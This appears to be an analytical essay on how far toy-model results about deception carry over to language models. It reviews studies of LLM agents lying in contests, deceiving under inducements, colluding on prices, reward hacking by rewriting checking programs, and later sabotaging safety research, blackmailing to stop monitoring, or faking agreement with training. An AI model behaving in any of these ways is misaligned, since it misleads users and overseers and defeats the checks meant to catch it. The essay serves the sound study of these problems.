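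An urn learner begins by lying half of the time, and thousands of rewards can move that rate to any level. These language models started with few falsehoods and went through the training data only once, so their final rates of falsehood reflect where they started much more than where the payoffs would eventually lead. The REINFORCE learner showed a similar effect, since a rare lie becomes common very slowly even when it is rewarded.

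Ying and colleagues studied six larger models, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-Max-Preview. Two agents bid for a contract in each of 50 scenarios, and each had information about its own costs and abilities. GPT-4o played both the client, which saw only the bids, and the auditor, which compared the bids with the facts. After a session, an agent reflected on what had happened and rewrote its own instructions, but it did so only once.

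When the prompt didn't mention deception, GPT-5's win rate rose from 6% to 48% after this revision, while the share of its sessions with at least one falsehood rose only from 94% to 98%. Before any revision, that share was already at least 84% in all six models. The study therefore shows already deceptive agents deceiving somewhat more often, and isn't evidence that competition makes honest agents deceptive.

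It is also unclear how much the extra falsehoods contributed to winning. When the researchers asked agents to revise their instructions towards honesty, Gemini won every contest. The auditor found falsehoods in a smaller share of Gemini's turns, about 40%, but counted more than five false claims per session. Better sales writing could explain much of the improvement in both versions.

The paper describes deception as an evolutionarily stable strategy, which means that once deception is common, rare agents using another strategy cannot spread. A single revision is not enough to establish this. In the population models, deceivers tended to lose their advantage as receivers stopped believing them, but the client here cannot learn to distrust bidders because it has no memory of earlier contests. Lying would be less profitable if the client remembered which winning bidders had failed to deliver,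 and testing whether the agents responded to that change would take many more revisions.

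## Judging an inference from a small model to a language model

In the reporting game, an agent that maximises its score lies whenever the checker examines fewer than about 27% of its reports. Someone might conclude that imperfect checking produces lying, and expect the same of a language model. But "imperfect checking produces lying" can mean at least five things:

- Existence: under some conditions, imperfect checking is enough to make an agent lie.
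- Comparative prediction: an agent lies less when a checker examines more of its reports.
- Threshold or rate: an agent stops lying once the checker examines 27% of its reports.
- Internal mechanism: an agent lies because it expects the checker to miss the lie.
- Forecast about a deployed system: a company's AI agent will lie to customers if the company audits a fifth of its reports.

Evidence for one version of a claim may be worthless for another, so the first step is to identify the version in question. The second is to ask what evidence the small model provides for that version, and which differences between the small model and the language model could change the conclusion. The third is to look for a test on language models and check that it addresses the same version.

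Writers can easily shift from one version of a claim to another. The survey *AI Deception*, for example, states that systems with enough capability and incentive "inevitably" deceive when outside conditions trigger it. The experiments it reviews show that some systems deceive, which is an existence claim, but "inevitably" makes it a forecast about all such systems. That forecast is hard to test, because if a system with an incentive stays honest, a defender can always reply that it was not yet capable enough.

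### Existence claims and the dispute over toy models

Existence claims need the least evidence. The reporting game shows that an agent can learn to lie without intentions, knowledge of people or training on human text. Extending the claim to language models requires at least one controlled case in which a model lies when checks are incomplete and is honest when they are complete.

Philosophers disagree about whether a toy model can support anything stronger. They often use the economist Thomas Schelling's model of segregation as an example. In it, two kinds of coin sit on an eight-by-eight board, and a coin moves only if fewer than, say, a third of its neighbours are of its own kind. Coins therefore stay put even when outnumbered two to one, yet the board almost always ends up sharply segregated.

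In *Credible Worlds*, Sugden (2000) asks how this could explain anything about real cities. He argues that the board is an imaginary city rather than a simplified real one, and that only an inductive inference can connect the two. Someone who has found segregation in Baltimore, Philadelphia and Detroit makes the same kind of inference when they expect it in Cleveland. According to Sugden, an imaginary city can also support such an inference if it is credible, meaning that it could exist given what we know about how the world works. He compares this to a realistic novel, whose characters are invented but behave as such people would.

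A credible story can still be false, and Sugden admits that he has no complete account of credibility. He also considers the more objective test of changing a model's details and checking whether the result still holds. Schelling's result would probably hold on a board of hexagons. But as Sugden points out, this test only compares models with other models. Similarly, trying a deception game with a hundred learning rules would show a lot about learning rules, but a language model answering a prompt may not be following any of them.

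The philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff requires less of a model in *Learning from Minimal Economic Models* (2009). He argues that a model that resembles nothing real can still teach us something if it presents a credible possibility we had ruled out. Someone who believed that only strong prejudice could segregate a city should be less sure after seeing Schelling's checkerboard model. Similarly, the robots that evolved to shine their lights away from food should weaken the belief that misleading signals require an intention to mislead. But someone who never held that belief learns very little from them.

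Reutlinger, Hangleiter and Hartmann (2016), in *Understanding (With) Toy Models*, argue that toy models are meant to give individual scientists understanding. A critic could reply that people often feel they understand something when they don't. The paper distinguishes embedded toy models, which belong to a well-confirmed theory, from autonomous ones, which don't. A model of one planet circling a star, for example, is embedded in Newton's mechanics. An autonomous model may show only how something could possibly come about. A two-box game that stands in for a language model is autonomous, because nobody has a well-confirmed theory of how language models choose between truth and falsehood.

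Of these accounts, Sugden's best supports conclusions about real systems, but it requires the small model to be credibly similar to the large one. During reinforcement learning, a language model becomes more likely to produce outputs that earned rewards, so it is broadly the same kind of learner as the urn learner. A finished model answering a prompt doesn't learn from rewards, so it resembles the urn learner much less.

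Calvano and colleagues acknowledge that using a value table raises concerns about external validity. They defend it partly on the grounds that Q-learning is a building block of more sophisticated learning systems. That argument is fair for systems that estimate the value of actions, but less convincing for language models, which developers often train with policy-gradient methods.

### Comparative predictions

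A claim that one quantity rises or falls with another should hold under different payoffs and learning rules before anyone applies it to another kind of system. Even the prediction that more checking reduces lying holds only if someone outside the reporting game sets the checking rate. When the checker chooses the rate, subtracting more from its payoff for each check increases lying but leaves the checking rate unchanged.

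An effect may also have the same direction in a small model and a language model but for different reasons. In the cheap-talk game, both Q-learners and language models conveyed less information as the bias grew, but probably through different mechanisms.

*DECEPEVAL* (Xu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is the most extensive test of incentives and opportunities to deceive in realistic work. It contains 1,532 pairs of tasks in fields such as medicine, finance and software. Both tasks in a pair have the same facts and tools, but the neutral version gives routine instructions and the other adds one of four inducements: pressure, an incentive, an opportunity to deceive, or a conflict between goals. In one example of an opportunity, the system checks only that the attachments are complete and otherwise accepts the agent's own account of its review. A language model judged whether each agent had misrepresented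 the facts it was given, and its judgments matched those of human volunteers in 97% of a sample of 100 cases.

Xu and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, on three families of task. Inducements raised the deception rate in all 27 combinations of model and task family, by an average of 42 percentage points. In tasks that involved using tools and reporting the results, each of the four inducements raised the deception rate in every model, and incentives produced the highest rate in eight of the nine.

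This supports the prediction that incentives and opportunities increase deception. It is weaker evidence about the effect of checking, because the tasks tell the agent about a gap in the checks rather than varying the share of reports checked. Mentioning the gap may also work as a hint to use it. A cleaner test would mention random checks in both versions and change only the percentage of reports checked.

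Comparing task families gives only weak evidence about whether models deceive less when a false claim can be exposed. Coding tasks come with tests that can expose one, and with an inducement, the average deception rate was 37% in coding, 51% in tool use and 87% in long tasks with many steps. But Claude Sonnet 5 and Claude Opus 5 deceived far more often in coding (68% and 64%) than in tool use (36% for both). Coding also differs from the other tasks in many ways besides having tests.

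### Thresholds and rates

The 27% threshold follows from the payoff table. Applying it to a language model requires knowing what the model gains from a lie and what it loses when a checker catches the lie. A prompt can assign 10 points to a lie, but the model doesn't receive any points and may not treat the number as a Q-learner treats a reward.

Researchers could test whether a language model has a threshold by giving it the reporting game at checking rates from 0% to 60%, seeing where lying drops, and then doubling the penalty in the prompt. If the model follows the stated payoffs, the drop should move from 27% to 16%. If it lies in 5% of cases at every checking rate, it has no threshold in this range, and its lying rate depends on something other than the payoffs. Even a drop at 27% might only mean that the model can calculate the threshold from the stated payoffs. It would not show at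 what checking rate the model stops lying in ordinary work, where nobody lists the payoffs.

The results in DecepEval show how poorly a single deception rate generalizes. Inducements raised Grok 4.5's rate from 3% to nearly 100% in the long tasks, and GLM 5.3-Flash's from 2% to 11% in coding. A rate measured on one of these models would be a bad estimate for the other, and a rate from an urn learner is even less related to either.

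### What happened with algorithmic pricing

Economists have had a similar argument about pricing software. Suppose two shops each earn 10 points a day at a high price. A shop that undercuts its rival earns 15 that day, but if the rival responds with low prices, both earn 6 a day until the price war ends. Undercutting gains 5 points once and loses 4 on each day of retaliation, so two days of retaliation make it unprofitable. The shops can therefore keep prices high without discussing it.

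In 2020, Calvano and three other economists reported, in a study separate from the one on cheap talk, that Q-learners could learn to collude. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024) recount in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* that researchers then questioned whether this mattered in practice, because Q-learners needed long and costly training and competitors could easily exploit a firm that used one. These objections cast doubt on the forecast that real firms would end up with colluding software, but not on the finding that Q-learners can learn to collude.

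Fish and colleagues put language models into the same kind of market. Two agents set prices repeatedly, and each saw both prices and its own sales, but not the formula for demand. The researchers prompted each agent to maximise long-run profit and didn't suggest colluding. The agents quickly reached prices well above the competitive level. With one prompt, their profits came close to what a monopolist would earn. A second prompt, which mentioned that a lower price could increase the quantity sold, led to lower prices that were still above the competitive level. The August 2026 version of the paper reports that the results also hold for GPT-5.2.

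The existence claim therefore transferred, but the learning time did not, because the language models needed no extra training to price this way. The mechanism transferred only in part. Like the Q-learners, the language models behaved as if they were punishing low prices for several rounds, with decreasing force. But their written reasoning also affected their prices. When Fish and colleagues reset a session and replaced an agent's reasoning with text that warned about price wars, the agent set substantially higher prices. Experiments with Q-learners could not have found this effect, because Q-learners have no written reasoning to replace.

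The critics were right that slow training limited Q-learners, but their objection didn't apply to a system that is already trained when it is deployed. This is a reason to be careful with arguments that a danger seen in small learners cannot occur in large ones. However, the episode doesn't prove that such results usually transfer. Fish and colleagues had to run the experiment to find out whether this one did, and people are more likely to remember a toy result that later appeared in a larger model than one that didn't.

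### Claims about internal mechanisms

A Q-learner's table contains nothing about checks, so expecting to escape one cannot be its reason for lying. At a checking rate of 20%, it estimates that lying earns about 4 points. Its estimate would be the same if nobody checked and every lie earned 4 points, so it could not tell the two situations apart.

A language model can read about the checker, so the explanation might be true of it, but showing that the model lies isn't enough to establish that. In *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, Shkolnikov (2026) imagines a program that flips two coins. One determines whether it announces a plan to trade on inside information, and the other whether it announces a plan to admit this. A quarter of the time, it announces a plan to trade and hide it, though nothing in the coin flips favours misleading anyone.

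Shkolnikov identifies four mistaken inferences and tests them on two models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B. The first mistake is to treat a later report as evidence of an earlier decision. The models were told to choose one of ten options secretly and reply only "DONE". Across runs, they later named options from the whole list. The text was identical in every run until the models named an option, so no run could have held its own secret choice. When the experimenter wrote a secret choice into the text, the models assigned that option a probability of about 99.9%.

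A language model's answer also doesn't establish which answer the model ranked highest, because the model gives each possible next word a probability and the software usually picks among them at random. When the software's settings allowed a false answer, about one answer in five was false, including some where the model had ranked the true answer higher. These false answers are much like the false signals that an honest urn sender produces while exploring.

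Even if a model really prefers a false answer, that preference may have nothing to do with misleading the listener. To test this, Shkolnikov used a story about a trading agent that had received an inside tip, and varied whether its manager already knew about the tip. When the manager didn't know, the preference for hiding the tip was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen. The difference was 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen with positively phrased questions, but only 8 and 1 with negatively phrased ones.

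The remaining mistake is to assume that the model invented the strategy. A prompt that gave the agent a motive to hide the tip had much less effect than one that also told it how to hide it. Adding those instructions raised the preference for concealment by a further 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen. Shkolnikov knows of no experiment showing that a deceptive objective originated in a model itself rather than in its prompt or training data.

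The experiment with the manager is the best template for testing the claim that a model lies because it expects the checker to miss the lie. Researchers could tell the model that an auditor will certainly read the original records, and see whether it lies less often. They would also need to vary the phrasing. Even a positive result wouldn't show how the model came to use this strategy, whereas researchers can see from an urn learner's training log which rewards produced each signal.

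The mechanism behind a deceptive tactic matters for choosing a remedy. If the tactic comes from the prompt, a developer can rewrite the prompt, but that may not help if the tactic comes from training. Someone who loses money because of a false report may not care about the mechanism, since functional deception does the same damage either way.

*Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) criticises research on AI "scheming" (the covert pursuit of goals that an AI's developers don't want) by comparing it with attempts in the 1970s to teach apes language. The paper faults the ape research for attributing human traits too readily, relying on anecdotes, and lacking a strong theory. Small simulations help with the last two faults because their payoffs are explicit and they are run thousands of times. They can make the first fault worse, because it is easy to forget that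 a "liar" in the two-box game is four counts of balls.

### Differences that could change a forecast

Forecasts about deployed systems are the hardest to support, because every difference between the small learner and the real system may matter.

Unlike an urn learner, which starts with no habits, a language model starts with a policy learned from human text, which can make deception more or less likely. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) trained language models on an arithmetic puzzle checked by a program. The models could edit both the puzzle and the program, so they could earn the reward without solving anything. When eight models trained on the reward alone, two learned to cheat. The researchers then gave the others 15,599 worked examples before the same training, and about 1.2% of those examples contained cheating. Afterwards, Qwen2.5-7B cheated on 96% of problems,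 while Llama 3.1 8B still hardly cheated. The rewards were the same throughout, so they cannot explain these differences.

The starting policy also affected how the models cheated. Qwen2.5-7B rewrote the checking program, as it had learned to do from its examples. A smaller model that learned only from rewards changed the puzzle's target to a number it could reach.

Ordinary language makes deception more likely, at least at first. In the two-box game, signal A cannot mislead anyone until the receiver has learned to rely on it. A person who reads "the download succeeded" already knows what the sentence means and may well believe it, so the first message can deceive. Whether lying remains common afterwards depends on how readers respond, and language lets them challenge a claim in ways an urn receiver cannot, such as by asking for the file.

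A language model can plan a lie, whereas an urn learner has to find one by chance. This makes complicated lies more likely in a language model, since a learner that explores at random may never try them. The effect is less clear for simple lies, because a model that can plan a lie can also predict the checks that would expose it, and Shkolnikov's results suggest that an incentive to lie doesn't always lead a model to do so.

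The next difference is generalisation from one task to another. An agent with a value table that learns to cheat in one situation learns nothing about any other, but a language model uses the same weights for everything it does, so learning to cheat on one task can change how it behaves on others. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, published by Anthropic researchers in 2025, studied models that learned *reward hacking*, or earning a training reward without doing the intended task. According to Jose and Stastny's *Shallow Beliefs* (2026), models that learned to cheat on coding tasks went on to sabotage safety research, reason about harmful goals, and fake agreement with their training.

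Jose and Stastny repeated the experiment on Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 coding problems with incorrect tests and a prompt that hinted at ways to cheat, such as ending the program before any test could run. Separate evaluations then gave the model a chance to blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system, or to frame a colleague for breaking financial rules. The model's overall score for misbehaviour rose as it learned to cheat, but did not rise in this way in runs where it never learned to cheat.

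Adding a sentence to the training prompt saying that reward hacking was acceptable in this case nearly removed the effect. The models still learned to cheat, but they scored about as low for other misbehaviour as models that had never cheated. Nobody could have predicted this from a payoff table, because the reward was the same with and without the sentence. The remedy may not be reliable, since researchers at the UK AI Security Institute found no measurable benefit from it in the models they tested.

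Jose and Stastny also tried changing the model's view of cheating in advance by training it on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as acceptable. The model then spoke of reward hacking more favourably, even when challenged. But after it learned to cheat, its misbehaviour scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 without the documents. The model's statements about cheating were therefore a poor guide to how learning to cheat would affect its behaviour. Generalisation can spread misbehaviour or contain it, so its effect on deception in a new system is unknown until someone tests it.

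A language model may also recognise that it is being tested, which an urn learner can do only if the programmer includes a cue among the situations it distinguishes. Xu and colleagues found a possible sign of this problem when they combined inducements for Claude Opus 5 in the tool-use tasks. With one inducement, the model deceived in 58.7% of cases and refused in 24.2%; with all four, it deceived in 19.3% and refused in 57.0%. The researchers suggest that the combination made the deceptive purpose more obvious. This doesn't prove that the model recognised a test, and they tried only one model and one order of inducements. But if obvious temptations trigger refusals, a crude test will make a model look more honest than it is in ordinary work. A model could also look less honest than it is, if it treats a strange scenario as fiction and lies as part of the role, so the direction of the error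 is unknown.

### Testing the forecast directly

A company that wants to know whether its agent will lie when audits cover a fifth of the agent's reports should test that agent, with its actual prompt and tools, on tasks similar to its daily work. The company would need to repeat the test after each update, because results for one trained model are weak evidence about its successor.

The audits can then provide their own evidence. Suppose the agent files 10,000 reports and the company audits 2,000 of them at random without finding a lie. The company can be 95% confident that the agent lies in fewer than about 0.15% of its reports, or about 15 of the 10,000. This assumes that an audit detects every lie and that the agent cannot tell which reports the company will audit. If the agent can tell, the result applies only to the 2,000 audited reports.
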